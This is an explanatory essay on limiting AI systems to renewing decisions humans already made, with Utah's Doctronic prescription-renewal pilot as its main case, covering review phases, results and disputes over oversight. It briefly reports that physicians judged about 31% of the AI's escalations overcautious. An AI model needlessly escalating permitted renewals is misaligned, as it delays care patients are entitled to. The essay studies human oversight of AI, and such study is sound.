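# Limiting AI to continuing decisions that humans have already made

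## What continuation-only authority is and why it looks safe

Continuation-only authority lets an AI system renew, extend or maintain a decision that a person has made, but not make a new one. Such a system may keep a subscription running, refill a prescription or prolong an employee's access to a database. A person still has to choose the subscription, prescribe the drug or grant the access in the first place. The clearest live case is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, which lets a company's AI process renewals of existing prescriptions and bars it from issuing new ones or changing a treatment plan.

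For example, a homeowner might compare several insurers, pick a one-year home insurance policy and tell an AI assistant to renew it each year on the same terms. The homeowner's choice of policy is the original decision, the human decision that later renewals continue. A renewal keeps an earlier decision in force for another period, and the time from one renewal to the next is a cycle, which here lasts a year. A renewal chain is the series of renewals since a human last decided the matter afresh. The instruction to the assistant is a standing permission, which the homeowner gives once and which covers later renewals without a new request.

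The homeowner chose the policy based on facts such as the cost of rebuilding the house and the absence of lodgers. These facts are the premises of the decision. If the homeowner lets out a room in the third year, the absence of lodgers becomes a stale premise, one that was true at the original decision and no longer is. The insurer may also change the small print a little each year, and the growing difference between the current policy and the one the homeowner picked is drift. If nobody renews the policy, it ends, which is a lapse. The assistant may instead hand the case back to the homeowner, which is escalation. The homeowner may then make a fresh decision, comparing insurers again as if no policy were in place.

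In its strict form, the limit lets the system extend a decision's end date but not change what the person chose. If a decision is a pair (c, t), where c is the choice and t is the date it expires, a renewal turns (c, t) into (c, t + k), where k is the length of one cycle. Few real arrangements are this strict. Insurance premiums rise, and pharmacies refill prescriptions with a different manufacturer's version of the same pill, so someone has to decide how much c can vary before a renewal counts as a new decision.

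### Three limits it resembles

Under human approval of every action, a person must approve each action an AI system proposes before it takes effect. Under continuation-only authority, a person makes the initial decision, and the system then acts alone for as long as that permission lasts. EngX, the online community of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, gives as a reason for the change that human review does not scale to every action, and that having to approve everything makes approval a routine, which carries its own risk.

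*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions already approve rules in place of individual acts, and proposes a matching construct for AI agents, the delegation envelope:

D = { a : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

Here a is a possible action, and the four conditions concern its meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure it follows and the institution's rules. Actions that meet all four form the envelope, and the agent may take any of them. At the boundary of the envelope it must ask, and outside it must escalate or abstain. Continuation-only authority is a narrow envelope with one more condition, that a human decision with the same content is already in force. The paper also defines an envelope for uncertain cases, in which the agent acts only if the probability that all four conditions hold reaches a threshold, and the threshold can only go up as actions become more serious.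 A designer could use it to require an AI to be more certain before renewing a prescription for a blood thinner than before renewing a magazine subscription.

Least privilege is the security principle of giving a system only the access it needs. In EngX's example, an AI that drafts messages should not be able to send them. Least privilege limits which functions a system can use, whereas continuation-only authority limits which decisions it may carry out with them. The insurance assistant needs to be able to pay an insurer, but it could use that same access to buy a different policy from a different company, so least privilege alone would not limit it to renewals.

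Advice-only systems never act. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) illustrates the difference between advising and acting with a firewall, the filter that guards a computer network: a system that recommends a change to the firewall needs different authority from one that deploys the change. EngX ranks four levels of authority: suggest, draft, route a request to an approver, and execute. A system with continuation-only authority is at the highest level, even though it does very few things. If it renews something by mistake, the renewal takes effect, whereas a mistaken suggestion would wait for someone to read it.

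### Pharmacists and stopgap budgets

People worked under limits like this long before AI systems did, and the nearest precedent is in pharmacy. American prescriptions carry a set number of refills, and patients sometimes run out when the prescriber is away. Most states let the pharmacist supply more of the drug when this happens. *Pharmacist Allowances for the Dispensing of Emergency or Continuation of Therapy* (DeRosa, Leung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed these laws and found that emergency refills typically cover 72 hours and continuation-of-therapy refills 30 to 90 days. Both exist because stopping a drug can also do harm. Patients who abruptly stop certain blood-pressure medicines can see their pressure rebound, and one patient in Ohio died after failing to get insulin refilled over a New Year holiday.

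The profession separates this power from prescribing. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy's *Report of the Task Force to Review Model Rules* (2023) describes emergency dispensing as a pharmacist authorizing refills beyond the prescription to prevent a break in therapy, so the pharmacist is continuing a decision that a prescriber made about this patient. Emergency prescribing usually happens under a standing order or a statewide protocol, without a prescription for the particular patient, so the pharmacist may be starting a treatment.

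Utah places many conditions on a single emergency refill. Under the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 145* (2020), a pharmacist may refill a prescription in an emergency without the prescriber's authorization if it can't be refilled any other way, the drug is not a controlled substance, the patient is currently using it and the prescriber is not promptly available. The refill must serve the patient's health, and the pharmacist must judge that it should go ahead. The pharmacist must also follow the prescriber's instructions and supply no more than the emergency requires. If the pharmacy has the prescription on file, the supply may exceed three days only if the prescription expired within the past 30 days or has no refills left. The limit is then a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed, whichever is less. The pharmacist must tell the prescriber as soon as practicable, and the same pharmacy may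 make only one such refill per prescription. The earlier version in Justia's *2012 Utah Code* (2012) set a flat maximum of three days.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) has since used this rule to defend AI renewals, arguing that Utah already accepts renewals based on dispensing records without the prescriber's approval at the time. It concedes that the comparison "is not a complete defense". A local pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and knows the patient's prescription history, sometimes from memory.

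The memorandum leaves out another difference, which matters more for continuation-only authority: many states limit how often a pharmacist may give such a refill. DeRosa and colleagues list 28 states with these limits. Seventeen allow only one refill, and nine more allow one per prescription or one every six or twelve months. Another 15 states permit the refills and set no limit on frequency. DeRosa and colleagues want pharmacists to have more freedom than this, but they suggest a maximum of 90 to 180 days' supply for legislatures worried about indefinite refills. The pharmacy precedent is therefore good evidence that a trained person can safely make one renewal, but it offers much less support for a long series of them.

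Government budgets offer a precedent for continuation-only authority, and one renewal sometimes follows another. When the US Congress has not passed the year's spending laws by October 1, it may pass a continuing resolution, which funds certain existing activities until Congress finishes the regular laws (Congressional Research Service, *Continuing Resolutions*, 2025). One year can require several. A resolution may forbid "new starts", meaning projects that had no such funding the year before. The Congressional Research Service reports that before the 2018 fiscal year the Defense Department identified about 75 weapons programs that the ban would delay, and nearly 40 that would be affected by a limit on production quantity. Even when the limit to existing activities works as intended, it keeps an institution doing the same things at the same rate as last year, whether or not its needs have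 changed.

### The case for the pattern

Delegating to a flexible machine raises an old difficulty. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene asks, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" Someone who tells an assistant to solve a problem does not add that it should break no laws and spend only a reasonable sum, but these unstated assumptions matter. Continuation-only authority avoids much of this difficulty because the person has already made the choice. The policy the homeowner picked presumably reflects whatever they cared about at the time, including concerns they never put into words.

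The choice also has a track record. A patient who has taken a drug for two years has had time to discover its common side effects, while a new drug may cause a reaction that nobody foresaw. This is Doctronic's main argument in *Utah Becomes the First State to Let AI Handle Prescription Refills* (2026). The company says that refills came first because they are low-risk and high-volume, and that renewing a blood-pressure medicine after two years in which "nothing has changed" takes little clinical judgment. Doctronic has a commercial interest in that view, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor, partly shares it. She says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that most of the 190 drugs in the pilot are low risk. However, she worries about scope creep, in which people agree to one use of AI and soon find they have allowed far more than they planned.

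Continuation-only authority also looks safe because the system has few options. In any one case, it can renew the decision, escalate it or let it lapse. It can prolong a bad arrangement or fail to prolong a good one, but it can't create a new one. This limits the kinds of harm it can do more than the amount. The American College of Physicians warns that both inappropriate continuation and interruption of therapy can cause serious harm, and EngX notes that automation repeats its mistakes, so a wrong decision becomes an incident when a system applies it to 5,000 tickets.

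Compliance also looks easy to check. To see whether an AI stayed within its authority, an auditor can compare the renewal's drug, dose and instructions with those on the previous prescription. This requires no medical training, and software could do most of it. Judging whether a new prescription was right for a patient requires another clinician, who may disagree with the first.

Common law has a similar rule for delegation between people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the rule: an agent may not delegate the principal's authority without the principal's consent, but may delegate a purely ministerial act, meaning one that requires no discretion. The rule does not apply directly, because an AI agent is not an agent in law. But if renewal is ministerial, leaving it to software delegates very little real authority.

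### The safety argument as an induction

Put together, these points suggest an argument with the shape of a mathematical induction, the method of proof that establishes a first case and then shows that each case guarantees the next. Call a decision sound at a given time if a competent person who knew the relevant facts at that time would endorse it. Let S(0) stand for the claim that the original decision was sound when the human made it, and S(n) for the claim that the decision in force after the nth renewal is sound at the time of that renewal. The argument then runs:

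1. S(0) is true.
2. For every n, if S(n) is true, then S(n + 1) is true.
3. Therefore S(n) is true for every n.

The argument is valid, and it applies to a chain of any length. If both premises hold, the fortieth renewal is exactly as safe as the first, and there is never a reason to stop. The first premise is easy to secure because a physician or a homeowner has already done the work of deciding. The case for safety therefore depends on the second premise, that soundness passes from each renewal to the next.

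The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which asked the state to suspend the Doctronic program, rejects that claim for medicine. "Each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", it wrote, because someone has to adjust doses, watch for side effects and new drug interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. On this view, a refill looks ministerial only because the physician's judgment so often leads to the same prescription.

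The disagreement is over the assumptions behind the second step. The first is that the facts have not changed. A decision that was right in January is still right in April only if the premises that mattered in January still hold. An AI system can therefore work exactly as designed and still renew something it should not. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's authority may become inappropriate without any change to the agent.

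The step also assumes that nothing builds up. Small differences between renewals might each be harmless but add up to a harmful one. Even identical renewals can have cumulative effects, because a tenth course of a drug comes on top of nine others. Utah's AI office has proposed that patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, see a physician at day 60 and every quarter after that, with checks on blood sugar, bone density and adrenal function. Such a schedule makes sense only if the length of treatment matters, and the induction doesn't account for length.

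Facts can change, so in practice the second step is "renew unless something has changed". This depends on the last assumption, that somebody will notice when a renewal should not go ahead, whether the patient, the pharmacist, a reviewing physician or the AI system itself. If nobody notices, the next renewal will be based on the faulty one, and an auditor who compares the two will find that they match.

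## A working example: AI prescription renewals in Utah

The Utah pilot operates under a contract between the state and Doctronic, a New York startup that runs an AI health assistant. Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has three signatures, dated October 23 and 24, 2025. For 12 months, the company's AI may authorize prescription renewals for Utah residents. The pilot launched in December 2025, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

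The agreement is a promise not to enforce certain rules. Utah law prohibits authorizing prescriptions without a license, but the state's Division of Professional Licensing has agreed not to pursue Doctronic for letting software authorize them, as long as the company follows the agreed procedure. The division also will not pursue clinicians who act only as the named prescriber, relying on the AI and never speaking to the patient. A renewal can therefore name a human prescriber who made no decision about that patient. Patients keep their right to sue, and either the state's AI office or the company can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. Such programs are often called regulatory sandboxes because companies can test a product while the state suspends some of its rules and monitors the test.

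Utah can suspend only its own rules, however. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The agency could change its mind.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose a patient in rural Utah takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug on Doctronic's list, and has no refills left. She opens a free account on the company's website. Before discussing her prescription, the company must tell her that she is talking to an AI, how it will use her data and how she can complain to the state. She then proves her identity through an outside service, probably CLEAR or ID.me, that meets a federal standard for identity checks. The check also stops people from opening several accounts to get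 extra refills.

Next she photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the drug, dose and instructions, and compares the name on the label with her verified identity. If the software can't match them, the process ends and she gets an email address for technical support.

The label on a bottle can be out of date, so the system also queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If her label shows 10 milligrams and Surescripts shows a later prescription for 20, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. So far, the system has only been working out what the original decision was and whether a human has since replaced it.

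The AI then interviews the patient in eight parts to assess whether the decision should continue. It confirms the drug's name, dose, frequency and route, and asks what condition she takes it for, whether the drug is working and whether she has noticed side effects. It checks her other medicines and supplements for interactions, and asks about recent changes in her health, including any laboratory tests she should have had. Finally, it confirms her allergies and asks about symptoms that the drug or the illness might cause.

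The AI compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If they support a renewal, it sends a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days to her chosen pharmacy, and the pharmacist sees that it came from an AI. If the case falls outside the guidelines, looks complex or raises a safety concern, the AI refers it to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any stage, and the pharmacist can also refer the renewal to one. Medical Economics (2026) reports a fee of $4 per renewal and a free video visit with a physician for patients the AI does not clear.

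Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, describes this work in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It calls refills "repetitive administrative tasks" that clinicians could hand over, but it also promises an interview that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process" of a licensed physician. If refills were only administrative, nobody would need the interview. By May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wanted Doctronic to remove a malpractice disclaimer from its terms of service, on the grounds that the company is in practice "exercising the clinical judgment" that exposes ordinary clinicians to malpractice claims. This is a serious problem for the idea that renewal is ministerial, because the regulator of the clearest live case thinks each renewal takes judgment.

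### The limits and a missing number

The ban on new prescriptions and changes to treatment covers even small adjustments, so the AI can't raise the patient's dose if her blood pressure has gone up and she needs more. It also can't renew controlled substances, or any drug outside an attached list of 192. The list includes vitamins, antidepressants, blood thinners and Alzheimer's drugs, as well as some drugs that patients often take only for short courses. It also includes ibuprofen, naproxen and several other painkillers, so Axios's report that painkillers are excluded can be true of only some of them.

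The agreement is much vaguer about how many times the AI may renew the same prescription. Patients may have "a limited number" of refills of each drug before they must see a Utah-licensed clinician, in person or by video. The number is supposed to follow the accepted standard of care for the drug, but the agreement doesn't give a number for any of the 192 drugs. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that a physician must evaluate patients "at regular intervals", but doesn't specify how long they are.

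This hardly matters for a single renewal, but for a chain of renewals it may be the most important number in the agreement, because it determines how long the AI can continue before a human decides again. A patient on 90-day supplies would see a clinician after about nine months if the limit were three, and after about three years if it were 12. Utah's rule allowing pharmacists one emergency refill per prescription shows that the state can write a precise limit.

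The other checks would not end a chain of AI renewals by themselves. When the patient returns after 90 days, she photographs the bottle from the AI's last renewal. Surescripts shows the same drug at the same dose, so both checks pass. If her answers haven't changed either, only a count of her earlier renewals would send her to a clinician. That clinician could be a Doctronic physician who has never met her, since the agreement doesn't require her to go back to the original prescriber.

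### Three phases, counted in two ways

Humans review all of the AI's decisions at first, then a smaller share. The signed agreement divides the pilot into three phases, measured by the total number of patients. In the press, *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) and Medical Economics instead describe a first phase that covers 250 renewals or requests in each class of drugs.

| Phase | Signed agreement | Press accounts | When a physician reviews the decision |
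|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | First 250 in each drug class | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 in each drug class | Afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | All later requests in that class | In the agreement, a monthly sample of 5–10% |

The agreement's drug list has nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health. If the press accounts mean these classes, physicians would check up to 2,250 decisions before renewals are issued and another 9,000 afterwards. How the reviews are counted also affects which drugs get checked. With a single count across all drugs, if most of the first 250 patients took blood-pressure medicine, the AI could leave phase one before a physician had reviewed any of its decisions on an Alzheimer's drug. Counting by class makes that much less likely.

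The parties may have switched the count from patients to drug classes after signing, which would have made the rules stricter. The director of the AI office can approve amendments to Doctronic's proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division.

Besides reaching that number, Doctronic must show consistent safety in phase one before phase two can start, according to the licensing division's April 2026 letter. The agreement lists what the company has to measure, including how often the AI approves a renewal and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no passing score. The state therefore has to judge whether the results justify lighter review.

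### What the first results can show

Doctronic reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them, and agreement rose to 97% after a second review. Physicians thought 31% of the escalations were overcautious. So out of every 100 cases, the first reviewer objected to six or seven renewals, and about two of those objections remained after the second review. The AI also escalated about nine cases that physicians thought it didn't need to.

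The 97% figure, which the company has publicized, probably makes the AI look better than it is. The licensing division's letter describes further review of cases in which the AI and the physician disagree. If the second reviewer sees only those cases, that review can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so a bad renewal that the first physician approved still counts as agreement. The 91% figure is a better guide to how often one physician would accept the AI's decision.

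The reviewers were not independent either. Nonalgorithmic describes them as Doctronic's own physicians, and the company compiles the monthly reports to the state. The reviewers also judged decisions the AI had already made rather than interviewing patients themselves, so if a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the AI and the physician could agree and both be wrong.

The number of cases is less certain. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the public radio station KUER published them in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In January, Doctronic's founders had told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in the first year.

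Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is about a quarter, far below 72%. The most likely explanation is that the 72% leaves out many people who made a request, perhaps because they failed the identity check or wanted a drug that was not on the list. Nonalgorithmic also reports 13 renewals that raised safety concerns and on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If these are the 3% that remained after the second review, the AI recommended about 430 renewals out of about 600 cases. The numbers fit together surprisingly well, but this is a guess because one set covers five months and the other nine.

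Nonalgorithmic wrote in November that the state was "only now" reviewing Doctronic's results, and that it was using 10 volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. It is unclear whether these volunteers or the company's reviewers flagged the 13 renewals. If the volunteers did, the rate of serious disagreement was a little over 2% assuming they reviewed every completed renewal, and higher if they reviewed only some.

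About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. It also said that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

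These results concern single decisions and don't show what happens to patients who renew repeatedly. In five months, a patient on 90-day supplies could renew only twice. The monthly figures specified in the agreement are the numbers of accepted and denied requests and how often physicians agreed. They don't include how many times in a row each patient has renewed. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but it may never learn that a patient's kidneys slowly got worse over a year of reasonable-looking renewals. The agreement provides for a yearly review of clinical outcomes, but only in phase three, which a 12-month pilot might not reach. The AI office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet either, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

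### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, requested a suspension on April 20, 2026, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had heard about the agreement only once the system was live. They argued that every refill needs a clinical decision, and warned that patients who keep refilling without assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

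The state refused the next day. The directors of the licensing division and the AI office replied that the pilot was still in phase one, so a licensed physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. In their view, the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also objected to how the board had acted, since its recommendations are supposed to come from public meetings.

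This is a good answer during phase one. But the pilot is meant to reach a stage where no physician looks at most renewals, which is what worried the board. The directors plan to use safe results in one phase to justify the next, but phase one can show only whether physicians accept individual renewals. They might accept every renewal for the board's patient on outdated therapy, because each one looks much like the last.

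The two sides also compare the AI with different things. The board compares it with a physician who reassesses the patient. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, has said, speaking for himself, that patients he sees after six months have often had a change in their medical history or situation. The AI office compares it with a covering clinician who works through a queue of refill requests and gives each one little individual attention, as often happens today. By that standard, the AI's eight-part interview looks fairly thorough. The office also points out that delay can harm patients, citing an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. But outcome data would be needed to show that the AI does better than clinicians working through the queue.

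Outside Utah's government, opinions differ just as much. Michelle Mello assessed the pilot fairly favorably in JAMA Health Forum. The Stanford summary, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), calls the pilot "a measured step". It counts the physician review of the first 250 patients among the pilot's meaningful safeguards, and notes that the pilot addresses provider shortages and cost. The consumer group Public Citizen opposes the idea itself, calling the pilot a dangerous first step toward autonomous medical practice and urging federal regulators not to ignore it. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania is closer to Public Citizen. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026), he concedes that refilling stable, long-term medicines may seem modest at first, but calls Utah's approach a flawed playbook and notes that similar pilots are due to follow.

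Another disagreement is about who is responsible for a mistake. When a physician wrongly renews a drug, a patient can complain about a named person with a license and an insurer. When software does so, according to a JAMA Internal Medicine article that Nonalgorithmic cites, five parties share the responsibility: the developer, the pharmacy, the state agency, a physician under contract who checked only earlier requests, and the patient, who agreed to the terms of service. When the AI office reviewed those terms in May, they capped damages per claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed exempting renewals in the pilot from the cap. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but according to the article, the terms also require individual arbitration.

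### Where the pilot stood in December 2026

Without an extension, the agreement and Doctronic's legal protection would have ended around October 24, 2026. Utah Code's *Program extension* (2026) limits a first agreement to 12 months and lets a company request one 12-month extension at least 30 days before the agreement ends, so Doctronic had to apply by about September 24. On December 1, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as operating under its agreement. If so, the state has probably granted the extension, which could last until October 2027.

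Utah's permission for the company expires on a set date and can be renewed at most once, if officials approve. The agreement sets no maximum number of renewals for a patient's prescription.

It is less clear whether phase two has begun. On May 6, the AI office said the pilot was still in phase one. If the threshold is 250 patients, as in the agreement, Doctronic had probably passed it by September, although some patients may have made several requests. If the threshold is 250 for each of the nine drug classes, as the press reported, Doctronic could have reached it in at most two classes, because it had completed fewer than 600 requests. Either way, the state would also have had to decide that the results were good enough.

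That decision may soon matter more, because Utah is considering a legal definition of human review. On November 24 the AI office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. According to Nonalgorithmic, a licensed provider would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and be able to change or reject it. Review would not count if it covered only a sample, happened afterwards, or was done by a clinician with too many cases or too little time to judge them properly.

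Under that definition, only phase one of the Doctronic pilot has meaningful review. In phase two, the physician reviews renewals too late, and in phase three, physicians review only a sample. The draft would still allow systems without meaningful review, but only under a sandbox agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. It would also treat whoever controls a system that acts before review as a health care provider, whom patients could sue for malpractice. These rules would address part of the complaint about accountability, but they would not limit how many times the AI may renew a prescription.

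### From renewals to care plans

The next pilot kept the renewal-only limit but moved to riskier patients. Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, has an agreement that lets an AI renew some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI can't issue new prescriptions or change doses, and it can't prescribe controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe adverse effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human. A physician checks the first 250 requests. Legion was still preparing to start on December 2, when *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it planned to renew prescriptions for stable patients.

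In October, Utah launched new pilots that range from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) counts three new pilots and reports that they could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the companies in the state's program now include Nolla and August AI.

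It is still unclear whether Nolla's or August AI's software may start a treatment. The state describes Legion's limits explicitly, but press accounts of the newer pilots are less clear. "Care plans and medications" could mean that an AI chooses a patient's first acne drug, or that it manages a treatment a clinician has already chosen. But acne care and postpartum therapy are whole courses of care, and it is hard to see how software could provide either without making some new decisions. Even an AI that only adjusts a clinician's first choice would be doing more than Doctronic's AI is allowed to do.

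Congress is also considering legislation that goes beyond renewals. H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI system qualify under federal law as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if a state authorized it to prescribe and the FDA approved, cleared or authorized it. The bill doesn't distinguish between first prescriptions and renewals, so any renewal-only limit would have to come from the state or the FDA. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again. Nonalgorithmic also describes a draft bill by Senator Bill Cassidy under which Medicare would test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own.

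All this partly supports Mello's warning about scope creep. In about a year, new agreements took Utah from one company renewing common medicines to several companies with a wider range of tasks. Stanford Law School reports that Doctronic has also been in talks to expand to Arizona and Wyoming. But there is no sign that Doctronic's AI has exceeded its authority, or that the state has let it start treatments. The AI office has even proposed taking a class of heart-rhythm drugs off the list.

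This is different from drift because officials approved each new pilot and could have refused. The Utah Department of Commerce also brought in third-party evaluators with the October pilots, a safeguard that Doctronic's original agreement did not include. But the state expanded the program before it had finished checking the results of the first pilot, which it may have intended as a test of whether AI could be trusted with more.

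Doctronic's proposal called renewals "an ideal starting point" and suggested that its AI could one day manage chronic conditions. The founders told Fortune that, if the system proved safe, they hoped to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics. That would take a new waiver, because the current one covers only renewals of verified prescriptions. But under the agreement, the state and the company could change the waiver by signing a written amendment, without the Medical Licensing Board's consent.

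## The line between continuing, changing and stopping a decision

The scope of Doctronic's waiver depends on what counts as a renewal. An act is a renewal if it leaves six features of the original decision unchanged: the person affected, the action, the amount, the purpose, the planned duration and the conditions. In the earlier notation, these features make up the choice c, and a renewal may change only the expiry date t.

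A request can match on five of the six and still need a new decision. These examples use drugs on Utah's list:

| Feature | Original decision | Request that needs a new decision |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Albuterol inhaler for a boy with asthma | The same inhaler for his sister, who also has asthma |
| Action | Lisinopril for high blood pressure | Losartan for high blood pressure |
| Amount | Lisinopril, 10 milligrams a day | Lisinopril, 20 milligrams a day |
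| Purpose | Duloxetine for nerve pain | Duloxetine for depression |
| Duration | Ketorolac for five days after an operation | Ketorolac for another 30 days |
| Conditions | Levothyroxine with regular blood tests | Levothyroxine without the tests |

Software can check the first three fairly easily because they usually appear on the label, but the purpose is harder to check. Suppose a patient takes duloxetine for nerve pain. The pain has gone, but she has become depressed and wants to stay on the drug. Her name, drug, dose and schedule all match, and duloxetine does treat depression. But no clinician has diagnosed her depression or considered whether another treatment would suit her better. Surescripts is unlikely to show the change because it holds what the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls "a fill record", not a clinical history. The AI has to ask why she takes the drug,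 and she may give the original reason.

An AI that continues a decision can also drop one of its conditions without anyone noticing. Nonalgorithmic points out that levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, need blood tests to be used safely. It also cites researchers who found nothing in public materials showing that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results. If a doctor decided that a patient should take a drug and have a blood test in six months, renewing the prescription without the test continues only part of that decision.

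Requiring the AI's decision to match the person's exactly would be too strict, but if the AI decides which differences are too small to matter, it is also deciding which parts of the person's choice were important. The person can avoid this by setting the tolerance in advance, for example by telling an assistant to renew an insurance policy only if the premium rises by less than 5%. Utah is stricter about some differences than others. A changed dose sends the case to a clinician, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) with Doctronic doesn't require the number of days' supply to match what the doctor prescribed.

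### Restarting a finished course

The expiry date on a prescription for a long-term drug such as lisinopril is mostly administrative. The doctor expects the patient to keep taking the drug and uses the date to bring them back for a check. With a short course, the end date is part of the treatment, so extending the course changes the doctor's decision.

Ketorolac is a strong painkiller. Its US labeling limits adults to five days in total, including any injections, because it can cause serious bleeding and kidney damage. The shortest renewal in Doctronic's agreement is 30 days, six times that limit. Suppose a man took ketorolac for five days after a knee operation, then hurt his back eight months later. A "renewal" would start a new treatment for an injury that no clinician has examined, even though his old label shows the right name, drug and dose and he again wants the drug for pain. A renewal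 on day six wouldn't have been appropriate either, because he would already have reached the five-day limit.

Doctors often prescribe benzonatate to relieve a cough that should clear up within a week or two. A cough the following winter is probably a new illness, possibly pneumonia. It could also be a side effect of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that commonly causes a dry cough. In that case the patient may need a different one, which Doctronic's AI can't prescribe.

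Even an exact renewal of a prescription for methylprednisolone, a steroid, can be wrong. A common pack contains 21 tablets for six days. The patient takes six on the first day and one fewer each day after that, then stops. Renewing the pack would take the patient from one tablet a day back to six. But some patients do take methylprednisolone for long periods, so the drug's name alone isn't enough to tell whether a request continues a treatment or restarts one.

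All three drugs are in the signed agreement and in Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, an undated list on the company's website. The agreement covers drugs that a licensed provider has "previously prescribed", and accepts an old label as evidence. It sets no limit on how old the prescription can be and doesn't require the patient to be taking the drug now. Utah's emergency-refill rule for pharmacists does require current use, and the same requirement here would exclude most requests to repeat a finished course. The AI's questions may catch many of these requests, but that depends on its judgment in each case, whereas a rule about current use would be easy to check.

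In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed a stricter rule for steroids such as methylprednisolone and prednisone. Under this rule, Doctronic's system would "categorically prohibit autonomous renewal of short-course taper regimens", and each course would have to be tied to an active prescription. This is a good way to draw the line because it restricts a type of treatment rather than the drug itself, so the system could still renew prescriptions for patients who take steroids long term.

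The proposal doesn't extend to ketorolac or benzonatate, although the reasoning applies to both. The office describes the list as maintenance medications and notes that it already excludes short-course antibiotics. But the list includes phenazopyridine, which relieves the pain of a urinary infection while an antibiotic treats the cause. If the AI failed to detect a new infection with its questions, it could supply the painkiller but not the antibiotic.

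### How eligible people lost Medicaid coverage

Declining to renew is also a decision, and it can do as much harm as starting something new. For example, US states run Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, and normally check every year whether each person still qualifies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress required states to keep people enrolled. Enrollment grew from about 64 million to 86 million, according to *Medicaid Eligibility*, a July 2024 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. States could start removing people again in April 2023.

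*Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter to states from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, explains that a state must first try to renew each person's coverage using reliable data it already has, such as wage records. If the data are sufficient, the person doesn't have to do anything; otherwise, the state sends a form for only the missing information. The state must do this separately for each member of a household.

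In an example from CMS, new evidence about income can end a child's Medicaid coverage, but a parent's failure to return a form can't. Maria and her four-year-old son John have an income of 200% of the federal poverty level. Their state's Medicaid program covers adults up to 133% and children up to 210%. The data already show that John qualifies, so the state must renew his coverage and send a form about Maria. If she never returns it, she loses her coverage and John keeps his. If she returns it with proof that their income is 230%, John no longer qualifies for Medicaid, and the state moves him to its separate children's insurance program.

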